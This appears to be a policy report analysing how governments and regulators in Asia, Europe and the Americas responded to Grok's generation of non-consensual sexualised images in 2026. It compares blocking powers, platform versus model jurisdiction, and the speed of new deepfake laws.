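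Part of the second change used geoblocking, which switches a function off according to the user's location. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that X said Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal". A country that clearly outlawed such images could therefore benefit from its law without ordering X to do anything, while users elsewhere got less protection.

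The restrictions were incomplete at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. A week later, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok mostly did not fulfil requests for bikinis but did produce images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

X later said its fix was complete on 20 January. In a letter to Brazilian officials, quoted in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026), the company said it had blocked all users worldwide that day from making non-consensual images of real people with Grok. X was defending itself, and there is some evidence against its claim. Six Reuters journalists submitted photographs of themselves on 14–16 January and 27–28 January, and got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. Some of those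 attempts came before 20 January, so the total does not measure how well the block worked, but Reuters concluded that the problem continued.

### Who could block without a court

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok through a ministry or a regulator, without first winning a court case. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, attributes this to experience. All three governments had previously blocked or restricted services over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and technical routine to respond to a new kind of harm.

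Trajano rejects the simpler explanation that these are religious countries offended by sexual images, because other conservative or religious societies met similar harms and responded less aggressively. The commentary names none of those societies, so the argument is hard to check. Its main point fits the dates, although it refers to a British ban on Grok that had not happened.

The amount of local abuse seems a weaker explanation. Most of the messages to Grok that Bouchaud collected were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. Indonesian and Malay were not among the top six. Many Indonesians could have been affected, since the country had 25.2 million X accounts in early 2025, the third-largest number in the world according to Ashri. Yet English-speaking countries, where most of the abuse probably took place, did not block Grok.

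Britain had no comparably quick way to block Grok, because Ofcom needs a court order, and its approach to other services suggests that it seeks one late in a case. In January Ofcom described a recent warning to the provider of a suicide forum. It planned to apply to the court only after issuing a provisional decision and giving the provider time to respond. If Ofcom waits for those steps when lives are at stake, it was unlikely to get Grok blocked within a week.

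The Commission's response is harder to explain this way, because it can impose interim measures itself but did not do so in January. X had announced two rounds of restrictions before the Commission opened its investigation, and these may have counted as the adjustments that would rule out a fast order. Still, the power to restrain a company is not enough to make an authority use it.

Brazil's agencies had many laws to draw on but responded mildly. The federal prosecutors (MPF), consumer secretariat (Senacon) and data-protection agency (ANPD) issued a joint recommendation that cited the constitution, the criminal code, the consumer code and the statute on children, among others. The ANPD had even tested X's new safeguards and found them insufficient. Yet the three agencies only recommended changes, and gave X up to 30 days to set up a procedure for finding and removing existing images (Nascimento,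 2026, *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok*).

Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute that had asked the government on 12 January to suspend Grok, compared the recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". Regulators were cautious partly because they did not see the whole platform as the problem, according to Santiago (2026), in *Brazil takes cautious approach on non-consensual sexual images from X's Grok*. Brazil had been tougher with the same company in 2024, when its Supreme Court suspended X nationwide after Musk defied an order. In January 2026, however, the complaints went to agencies rather than a court. Those agencies issued a firmer order on 11 February, after concluding that X had not been transparent about its measures.

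### What officials had to prove

Indonesia's rule also made a breach unusually easy to show. Article 9 of the regulation requires a company to ensure that its system does not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content, so one unlawful image is arguably enough. Malaysia's section 233 bans obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content, so there too the focus is on the image itself.

The European rules concern how a company behaves. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies the relevant duties as articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require X to assess and reduce the risks of its services. The Commission is also investigating whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Officials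 can't determine that from the images Grok produced and need evidence from the company, so the Commission began by ordering X to keep its files.

British law has the same feature. Ofcom set out to examine whether X had assessed the risks to people in Britain, taken "appropriate steps" against illegal images and removed them swiftly. The Act also did not allow Ofcom to investigate illegal images that people made in the separate Grok app. Some of the delay in London and Brussels therefore probably comes from what their laws require officials to establish.

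An obscenity law also helps an authority act quickly because it can cover an image without any inquiry into whether the person in it agreed. Other laws set higher thresholds. Australia's eSafety Commissioner received reports about Grok from late 2025 and reviewed some as possible child exploitation material, but none had met the legal test when Hendrix and Jahangir recorded the case.

India applied its obscenity provisions first but did not block Grok. Its ministry cited several sections of the Information Technology Act, along with laws against the indecent representation of women and sexual offences against children. On 8 January the Times of India reported that the government was not fully satisfied with X's reply. Three days later, government sources said X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to a report carried by LexisNexis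 (2026). Perhaps the threat to X's safe harbour made a block unnecessary, or perhaps the government settled for less than Malaysia did. In these cases, governments with obscenity laws tended to make demands early, but they did not always block Grok.

Some of the argument was about whether X or its users were responsible for the images. On 8 January Patrick O'Donovan, Ireland's communications minister, said that responsibility for generating explicit images lay with users and not with X. The Irish Examiner called this a break with his government colleagues. Musk similarly warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In Brazil, X's local company argued that the Grok account was like any other user's account.

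If only the user is responsible for an image Grok generates, the natural response is for the police to pursue individual users, and a regulator has little to order the company to do. Brazil's three agencies rejected that view. They reasoned that such an image comes from an interaction between a user who types the instruction and a tool that X built and offers to the public, which makes X a co-author rather than just an intermediary. Malaysia's regulator avoided choosing between the two by announcing investigations of individual users and also blocking the tool.

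O'Donovan's opinion probably didn't delay Ireland much, because the Irish media regulator was already working through the Commission. But it shows that governments can see the same images and disagree about whom to restrain. A government has to decide that before it can issue any order, whatever the law allows.

### Did governments fear Washington?

Another possible explanation is that governments close to the United States avoided restraining an American company whose owner is politically powerful. Trajano mentions a dispute between the American and British governments over Grok, and notes that the US government had moved in December 2025 to roll back AI regulation it called "cumbersome". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said by 11 January that the government was not considering a ban on X.

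The dates only partly support the explanation that governments held back for fear of Washington. Britain and the Commission contacted X or issued an order within five days and later opened formal investigations. If fear had been decisive, even their first steps should have been slow. The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, announced a ban. Fear could still have discouraged Britain, Canada and the Commission from going beyond an investigation, but the legal obstacles already described would have caused the same delay without it. No official in these accounts gave American retaliation as a reason for holding back, though officials would seldom admit to that.

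The US federal government did the least. Senator Ted Cruz called the images "a clear violation of my legislation", referring to the Take It Down Act, a law on intimate images that Congress passed in 2025. The Department of Justice promised to prosecute anyone who produced or possessed AI-made child sexual abuse material, apparently without mentioning Grok or xAI. Three Democratic senators wrote to Apple and Google on 9 January, asking them to enforce their app-store rules. None of this required X to do anything. On 19 January, Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described Grok as still operating in the US "with limited government intervention". Conger and colleagues list the United States among the countries that opened investigations, but they may have been referring to California.

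The other two explanations do little to explain why these governments responded differently. Some of the images showed children, but officials in every country could see them, so they cannot explain why Indonesia blocked Grok and Canada did not. Bills influenced what politicians promised, but none of the blocks depended on a new one. Solomon pointed to Canada's Bill C-16, which would make sharing intimate deepfakes without consent a crime, and a Polish lawmaker used the scandal to argue for a digital safety law, according to Fortune (2026).

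### How the blocks worked and ended

At seven in the morning on 12 January, two days after Indonesia announced its block, Kompas could still open Grok on Grok's website and inside X, and the chatbot answered questions. Only paying subscribers could freely make or edit images, but X had imposed that limit itself. Ashri suggests that the block was still taking effect and that some people were using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Users also complained that X's direct messages had stopped working. The minister had not said which parts of Grok the block covered or how long it would last.

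Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Officials had met X representatives two days earlier, and X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator said it would monitor compliance but did not describe the safeguards, The Sun Malaysia reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether X did more for Malaysia than it had already announced for everyone.

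Indonesia kept its block in place longer. On 26 January its minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary commission that Grok would stay blocked until the government was certain of compliance, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). X then wrote to Hafid, committing to stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal enforcement and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry began restoring access on 1 February, 22 days after the block began.

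Indonesia restored access to Grok conditionally. The ministry said it would keep checking whether X carried out its promises and would block Grok again if it found violations, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring, called X's letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

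## Platform or model: who had authority to act

On 3 February 2026, three weeks after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone Grok service, even though that service could produce the same fake picture of a woman as the Grok account on X. Ofcom's powers are mostly platform jurisdiction, which is authority over a service because users share content on it. To act against the standalone service, it needed model jurisdiction, which is authority over an AI system or its developer because of what the system can produce, whether or not anyone shares the result. Ofcom had a law in force and a scandal involving children, but it lacked power over xAI, one of the two companies that could fix the problem.

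### What the Online Safety Act covers

The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates three types of internet service. The first is a user-to-user service, where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. Under section 3, a service qualifies if it has a function that allows this, even if nobody has shared anything yet. The second is a search service, which includes a search engine. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes a search engine as a tool for searching more than one website or database. The third is a service that publishes pornography itself, which must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. A service that fits more than one description must meet all the corresponding duties, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

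The Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to the person using it, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of what the chatbot generates may be exempt from the duties on illegal content, which apply only to certain kinds of content. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) explains the definitions. "User-generated content" must be something another user may encounter through the service, so a conversation between one person and a bot probably doesn't count. "Search content" is what people may encounter in search results. The Act covers ChatGPT because it can search the web, but a picture it generates from its own model is not a search result.

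Grok's replies on X were a much easier case, since X is a user-to-user service and anyone there could see the pictures. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) called Grok on X "clearly in scope". But Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questioned whether output from a chatbot controlled by the provider counts as regulated content, even on a social network. X could try that defence for the Grok account, but it would fit badly with its local company's argument in Brazil, which compared the account to any other user's. On that comparison, Grok's pictures would be user-generated content and the Act would cover them.

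Ofcom's investigation of X also covers only part of the scandal. Simmons & Simmons pointed out in January that it would not address people's use of Grok to create the images, because the offence of creating them was not yet in force and was not among the "priority offences" that trigger the Act's strongest duties.

In its February statement, Ofcom said it was still demanding answers from xAI and might investigate the company's age checks. Ofcom could therefore pursue xAI for letting a teenager see lawful pornography, but it had no power to investigate the same service for creating an illegal image of a child.

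### How data-protection law reached the developer

The Information Commissioner's Office had authority over both the platform and the model's developer, and on the day of Ofcom's statement it opened investigations into X's Irish company and xAI. Data-protection law applies to the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A photograph of a woman is personal data whether the altered version appears on a social network or stays in a private chat.

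The law applies to companies that develop AI systems as well as those that deploy them, if the systems process personal data. The ICO therefore planned to examine the companies' legal grounds for using people's data, their technical design choices, and the safeguards on the Grok model (ICO, 2026). It can issue enforcement notices and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO had confirmed on 7 January that it had urgently requested information from both companies, so its wider authority did not delay its initial response.

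Data-protection law gives regulators only partial authority over a model. A realistic sexual image of a child who doesn't exist is illegal in Britain, but it may not contain any identifiable person's data. The ICO would then have to look for a breach elsewhere, perhaps in the photographs the developer used for training. Instructions for suicide or fraud would be even harder to treat as a misuse of personal data.

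Ireland's regulator chose a narrower target under very similar law. On 17 February the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X's Irish company alone, covering Grok "within the X platform". The inquiry is examining, among other things, whether X built data protection into the feature's design and assessed its impact beforehand. The Commission described itself as the lead authority for that company across the EU. A regulator's reach depends partly on where a company has its European base, which may explain why the Commission left xAI out.

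### Whether Grok is part of X

In the EU, much of the argument about X's duties depends on whether Grok is part of X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks even if nobody complains. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being among those risks.

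Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok or mentioned it as a potential risk. Yet X had used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", but concluded that its controls were managing the risk and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

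X's omission is easiest to defend if Grok is a separate service that appears on X. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and identified three variants of Grok. In her view, Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and X had to assess it in both cases. This seems right for the Grok account, which replied to X's users under other people's posts. Her view is harder to apply to the standalone app, which people can use without opening X.

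The European Commission has so far largely avoided the question of who is responsible for the Grok app. Its investigation concerns "the deployment of Grok's functionalities into X", so it can examine X's choices without settling that question. But a decision against X on those terms might do little about images people make privately in the Grok app.

A proper assessment might have exposed serious weaknesses well before the scandal. Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in press reports that Vergnolle cites. By the last quarter of that year, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users, by one estimate.

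Indian law also treats X as an intermediary, a carrier of other people's content, and the ministry's notice accused X of failing to carry out the due diligence the law requires of intermediaries. The threat to X's safe harbour, which shields it from liability for users' posts, has more force against a social network than against a private chatbot, which generates its own answers and hosts fewer posts.

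Malaysia's section 233 regulates content, so the regulator could block Grok without first settling whether X or xAI was responsible for its design. This older kind of rule, on indecent material, let Malaysia control an AI tool sooner than Britain or the EU could under their newer platform laws.

### One image made in three ways

Suppose a man in Britain uses AI to turn a photograph of an adult colleague into a fake nude without her consent. He might get the same picture whether he asks Grok in a public reply on X, uses the standalone Grok service in a private session with no web search or sharing, or runs a downloaded image model on his home computer.

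| How he makes the image | Who could act in January 2026 | What had changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply on X | Ofcom against X, under the Online Safety Act; the ICO against X and xAI, under data-protection law; possibly the police against him, for sharing it | Police can also pursue him for requesting or creating it; Parliament has added a 48-hour removal duty for platforms |
| Private session with standalone Grok | The ICO against xAI; Ofcom only over age checks | Police can pursue him for requesting or creating it; ministers have power to bring the chatbot under Ofcom, but have not yet used it |
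| Downloaded model at home | Nobody against him, unless he shared the image or threatened to | Police can pursue him for creating it; still no regulator over his use |

The police had a possible case over the public reply because sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, though a defence lawyer might have argued that the Grok account, not the man, shared the picture. Creating such an image, or asking for one, became a crime on 6 February. The criminal law then covered all three methods, but the offence applies to the man and gives no regulator power over the company that supplied the tool. Police may also never hear of an image that he keeps to himself.

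If the colleague had been a child, the man would have been breaking the law in January whichever of the three methods he used, because British law already banned possessing such images of children, including artificial ones. That would have changed what police could do about him, but it would not have given Ofcom power over a private chatbot.

In the EU, the Commission could investigate the public reply under the Digital Services Act, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission could examine X's use of the woman's photograph. For a private session in January, data-protection law was the more promising basis for action. The EU ban on nudification tools, in effect since the start of December, gives authorities a rule that covers the tools themselves.

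A model running on a home computer remains the hardest case everywhere. Data-protection law generally exempts purely personal activity, and a program running offline is not an internet service that Ofcom can supervise. A regulator might instead look at whoever released the model or hosts it for download. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images into 11 categories, including datasets, models, apps, search engines, developer platforms and payment processors. It reports that people have adapted open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, into tens of thousands of variants designed to make these images.

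Ding and colleagues argue that rules aimed at one category leave the others working. For example, after Reddit banned a large deepfake forum in 2018, many of the forum's members moved to the site MrDeepFakes. Ding and colleagues also found a version of Ofcom's problem in American law, because several states criminalize creating these images but don't clearly define who in the AI supply chain counts as the creator.

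Platform jurisdiction does have one advantage over rules for chatbots, which is that Ofcom doesn't need to know which model produced an image. If the man later posts his home-made picture on X, Ofcom can examine how X handles it, since the Online Safety Act treats shared AI images the same way as content that people make themselves.

### How Britain is bringing chatbots within its law

British officials knew about the gap before X launched Grok's editing feature. In November 2025 a minister told the Commons that the government had commissioned work on possible gaps, after an MP raised cases of chatbots encouraging young people to kill themselves (Westminster Brief, *Online Safety*). On 10 December another minister asked lawmakers to point out gaps (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). Ofcom published a list of exclusions on 18 December, which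 it would repeat in February, and X launched the editing feature on 29 December. The scandal made an existing problem urgent, much as the 1937 poisonings did for American drug law, but Britain had no finished legislation ready.

The government announced on 16 February that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later ministers added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explains the clause. It does not regulate any chatbot directly, but lets the Secretary of State make regulations that bring AI services under the Act and give Ofcom matching powers to gather information and enforce the rules.

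Hanson and Levitt argued that leaving the details to regulations would let the government consult on new risks and then move quickly. The drawback is that ministers would gain a very broad power. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* noted that they would be able to amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content.

The bill became law on 29 April, 72 days after the announcement. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the same Act introduced the duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and banned nudification tools. Two law firms, Wiggin and Clyde & Co in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, say the Act also makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. If they are right, prosecutors have a power over some developers that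 Ofcom still lacks.

Ministers did not consult on how to use their new power until 8 December. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) set a closing date of 26 January 2027 and promised regulations later that year. Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) that the government was asking how to close the gap, not whether to. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, along with tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content, and then reduce it. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

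Britain made its promise 44 days after Reuters reported the flood of images on 3 January, and took the power after 116 days. On day 339 it was still asking which services the duties should cover. Meanwhile, Ofcom had much the same authority over a private Grok session as it had in January.

Even the finished regulations may not cover a model on a home computer. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the new Act describes "AI services" as internet services capable of producing AI-generated content. That description fits a website that runs a model for its visitors, but not a program running offline on someone's own computer.

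### Are new powers over models necessary?

The British government's main argument for giving regulators authority over models is consistency. Two chatbots that pose similar risks can be subject to different legal duties because only one of them searches the web or has a share button. Neither feature has much to do with whether the chatbot will undress a woman in a photograph or encourage a teenager to self-harm. Harm can also be done before anyone shares anything, particularly when a chatbot talks to a vulnerable person in private.

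Rules for large platforms also miss many of the places where sexual deepfakes appear. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. This broad category included eight members, all women, who appeared in manipulated images that were live on a site, and 22 whose biography or portrait appeared beside a link to a nudification app. It also included old search listings and pages under a member's name that might never have held an image.

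The smaller number is the better measure of actual fake images, but the links matter to the argument about models because they send visitors to a tool before an image exists, when a removal rule can't help. Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites. They want the nudification ban to cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

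Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more law. X already had to assess the risks of Grok, and in her view it failed to do so for years. If the Commission cannot enforce that duty when the content includes child sexual abuse material, companies may ignore a new provision as well. The EU's new ban took effect while the Commission's case against X was still pending under the old law, which gives her argument some support.

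Rei-Anderson instead objects that the Online Safety Act is a poor tool for regulating what a model generates. The Act requires companies to consider their algorithms and how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread. That test would miss most of what makes a chatbot dangerous in a private conversation. Calling the gap a loophole understates the work needed to close it, because adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would subject them to duties written for social networks. Rei-Anderson points to privacy law as an existing alternative and hopes the government will not extend the Act hastily.

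There is a strong argument for better enforcement in the case of images on X. Ofcom and the Commission both had authority over the platform, but neither ordered it to change anything in January. With power over xAI as well, they would still have had to gather evidence and hear from the company, which already slowed the cases against X. More authority might have led to a second slow investigation.

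Platform law gave regulators much less authority over Grok's own app and website, which X's first restriction did not cover. Ofcom could not have ordered xAI to stop creating illegal images there, however strictly it enforced platform duties. The ICO's case shows that Britain had some authority over the developer, but only through the personal data in the pictures. Regulating illegal output that involves no identifiable person seems to require new authority over models.

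The design of a duty to prevent illegal output will matter as much as its existence. Rei-Anderson warns that such a duty could push companies to monitor private conversations. It could also burden sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, if each site had to check every model it hosts for possible illegal uses. A narrower duty to test a system before release and build in safeguards would avoid some of that monitoring, but it would do little to stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and removing the safeguards.

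## How deepfake laws passed quickly

UK ministers signed a new sexual-deepfake offence into force 12 days after Reuters reported the flood of Grok images, and the EU had banned nudification tools by the end of the year. But if Kingdon was right about policy windows, most of the work on any law that arrives this fast should predate the scandal. The dates when each law was drafted, passed and brought into force can show whether it did.

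### Britain's offence was already on the statute book

Parliament often passes an Act without setting start dates for some sections, and a minister sets them later by regulations, a step called commencement. On 15 January 2026 Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), whose two short paragraphs name the regulations and bring section 138 of the Act into force on 6 February.

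Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence to intentionally create an image that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Asking for such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked is abroad. Either offence carries up to six months in prison, a fine or both, but defendants have a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse.

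Ministers had wanted an offence of this kind for almost two years. The UK government's *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation* (2024) announced one on 16 April 2024, as an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2024) noted that the bill was still going through Parliament when the prime minister called a general election, and the bill went no further.

Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, then introduced her own bill on the issue. According to LBC's *Deepfake abuse crackdown a ‘really important blow in battle against misogyny’*, the new government did not support her bill but agreed to add an offence based on her proposals to its data bill. The government's clause appears in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Amendments to be moved on report* (2025), dated 22 January 2025. On 5 February, the Lords agreed to an amendment creating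 the offences, and the data bill received Royal Assent on 19 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

The 2024 version of the offence applied to people who made images "maliciously and without consent", so a man could have argued that he made a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement and did not mean to distress her. The 2025 Act does not require malice, and his motive matters only if it amounts to a reasonable excuse. The lost election delayed the offence, but the version Parliament eventually passed is easier to prove.

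For the next 232 days the offence was law but was not in force. In *Intimate Image Abuse*, Levitt (2025) answered a request for a timetable on behalf of the Ministry of Justice. She said on 24 November that the government would bring the offence into force "as soon as practicable", taking into account the effect on the criminal justice system, but she gave no date. A member of the Lords asked again on 5 January, when the Grok images were already in the news. On 12 January the technology secretary told the chair of the Commons technology committee that the matter was urgent, and Davies-Jones signed the regulations three days later.

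The government's explanations suggest that the scandal set the date. Levitt (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, attributed the earlier delay to preparing the police and courts, but neither of her two answers suggests that they had become much readier in the seven weeks before the signature. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told a parliamentary committee that the issue had "drawn intense public concern in recent weeks". Ministers might have brought the offence into force later in 2026 anyway, so the scandal may have sped this up by a few weeks or many months.

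Even this quick step came too late to cover the images that prompted it, because a new criminal offence does not apply to earlier conduct. People who used Grok to undress women in the first week of January had not committed the new offence of creating such images, although sharing them was already a crime. The offence also does not apply to the companies behind the tools, although Andrews wrote in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban* that it made it illegal for AI image services to offer this capability.

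Section 138 covers only England and Wales, so when people in Scotland and Northern Ireland saw the same Grok images in the same week, their governments had no enacted offence to bring into force. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly dated 28 August, reports that both governments had recently consulted on creation offences. Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add them to a bill already before the Assembly. Neither place had such an offence 237 days after the Reuters report, whereas England and Wales had brought theirs into force within 34 days.

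Britain had also already planned its separate ban on supplying nudification tools. Hanson and Levitt say the government had announced it in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and introduced the clause in response to an amendment by another peer, Baroness Bertin. Andrews likewise reports that ministers were pursuing a ban before Grok made it urgent. They put it in the Crime and Policing Bill, which also carried the power over chatbots. The Home Office published police guidance on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

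### The EU added a ban to a bill it was already negotiating

The EU had to write a new ban on nudification because it had none waiting to be brought into force. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly to simplify the rules and postpone some of them. The proposal did not mention nudification. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent ban to its own. Legislators therefore wrote the ban two to three months after the Grok images appeared.

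From there they moved quickly, partly because the package also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 or later. If the negotiators had missed the August date, companies would have had to follow rules that the EU was about to delay. A stand-alone ban would not have had this deadline. Parliament approved the package on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the official journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline.

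The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The person must consent to the generation or manipulation itself, so a woman who posts a holiday photograph or once agreed to pose nude has not agreed to an AI alteration that exposes more of her body. A company whose product is meant to make such images of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A parallel ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material has no consent exception.

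A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as a nudification app. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general tool without reasonable and adequate precautions when such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without much technical modification. The second test matters for chatbots like Grok. When British ministers promised their own ban in January, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the technology committee, said it was unclear whether that ban would cover multi-purpose tools.

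The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, suggest what a careful provider would do:

- clean the training data
- train the model to refuse such requests
- filter prompts and outputs
- watch for abuse
- let people report it.

Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report, so safeguards that worked at launch may not be enough later. For an open-source release, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributed the model.

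The ban covers nudification apps more clearly than it covers many of the Grok images. Users typically asked Grok to put people in bikinis, and the recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. A company could probably let users put a stranger in an ordinary bikini without breaking this rule, though it might break others. It probably couldn't let them add transparent clothing or depict a sexual act. The negotiators had months to examine the Grok case and chose the narrower rule, which they justified in the recitals as a proportionate limit on free expression.

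The EU ban on AI nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and whichever is higher for larger ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the older Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

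Companies do not yet have final guidance on what the ban requires. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had no draft to work from during the 131 days between the law's publication and its application. The law is binding without guidelines, but companies have little else to help them decide whether their filters are "adequate".

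### South Korea changed its law in a month

South Korea had already been through one Telegram scandal. In the "Nth Room" case, which became widely known in early 2020, men used chat rooms on the messaging service to sell sexual images they had blackmailed women and girls into making. In March 2020 the National Assembly made creating sexual deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. However, prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the image, and keeping or watching one was not an offence.

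In late August 2024, newspapers reported that Telegram users were trading fake nudes of classmates, teachers, soldiers and relatives, sometimes in chat rooms organised by school or university. President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered a crackdown on 27 August. The Assembly passed amendments 30 days later, on 26 September, and they took effect on 16 October.

The amendments removed the need to prove intent to distribute. They also raised the maximum sentence for creating a sexual deepfake to seven years and made it a crime to possess, buy, save or watch one, punishable by up to three years in prison. Bailie calls the result one of the most comprehensive laws of its kind.

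Most of this was new criminal law, and the scandal clearly set the timetable. But the Assembly had already settled in 2020 what a sexual deepfake was and whether making one should be a crime, so it only had to delete a condition, raise a number and add an offence. The day before the vote, a committee changed the new offence to require prosecutors to show that viewers knew what they were watching. Members removed that wording before the Assembly passed the bill, so an issue that affects anyone who clicks on a link got about a day's attention.

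Both sides wanted South Korea's amendments, so they passed even though Yoon's party was in a minority and had terrible relations with the opposition. In Ontario and New Brunswick, by contrast, the dog laws depended on whether the government controlled the legislature. Such control probably matters most when the parties disagree about the remedy.

### The Take It Down Act needed two Congresses

American lawmakers took much longer, though they had at least as much publicity to respond to. In October 2023, boys at high schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used AI to make fake nudes of girls in their classes. Two of the girls, both 14, became campaigners. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the company removed it.

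Joseph Morelle, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, had already introduced a federal bill, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, in May 2023, five months before the school cases. Congress did not pass that bill. It later passed the Take It Down Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 18 June 2024. Cruz said that Snapchat had left fake images of the Texas girl online for nearly nine months, until his office intervened.

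That complaint helps explain the Act's two parts. One makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. According to Bailie, the maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults. The other part requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The Act does not criminalise creating an image and keeping it private, so it is narrower in this respect than the British and South Korean laws.

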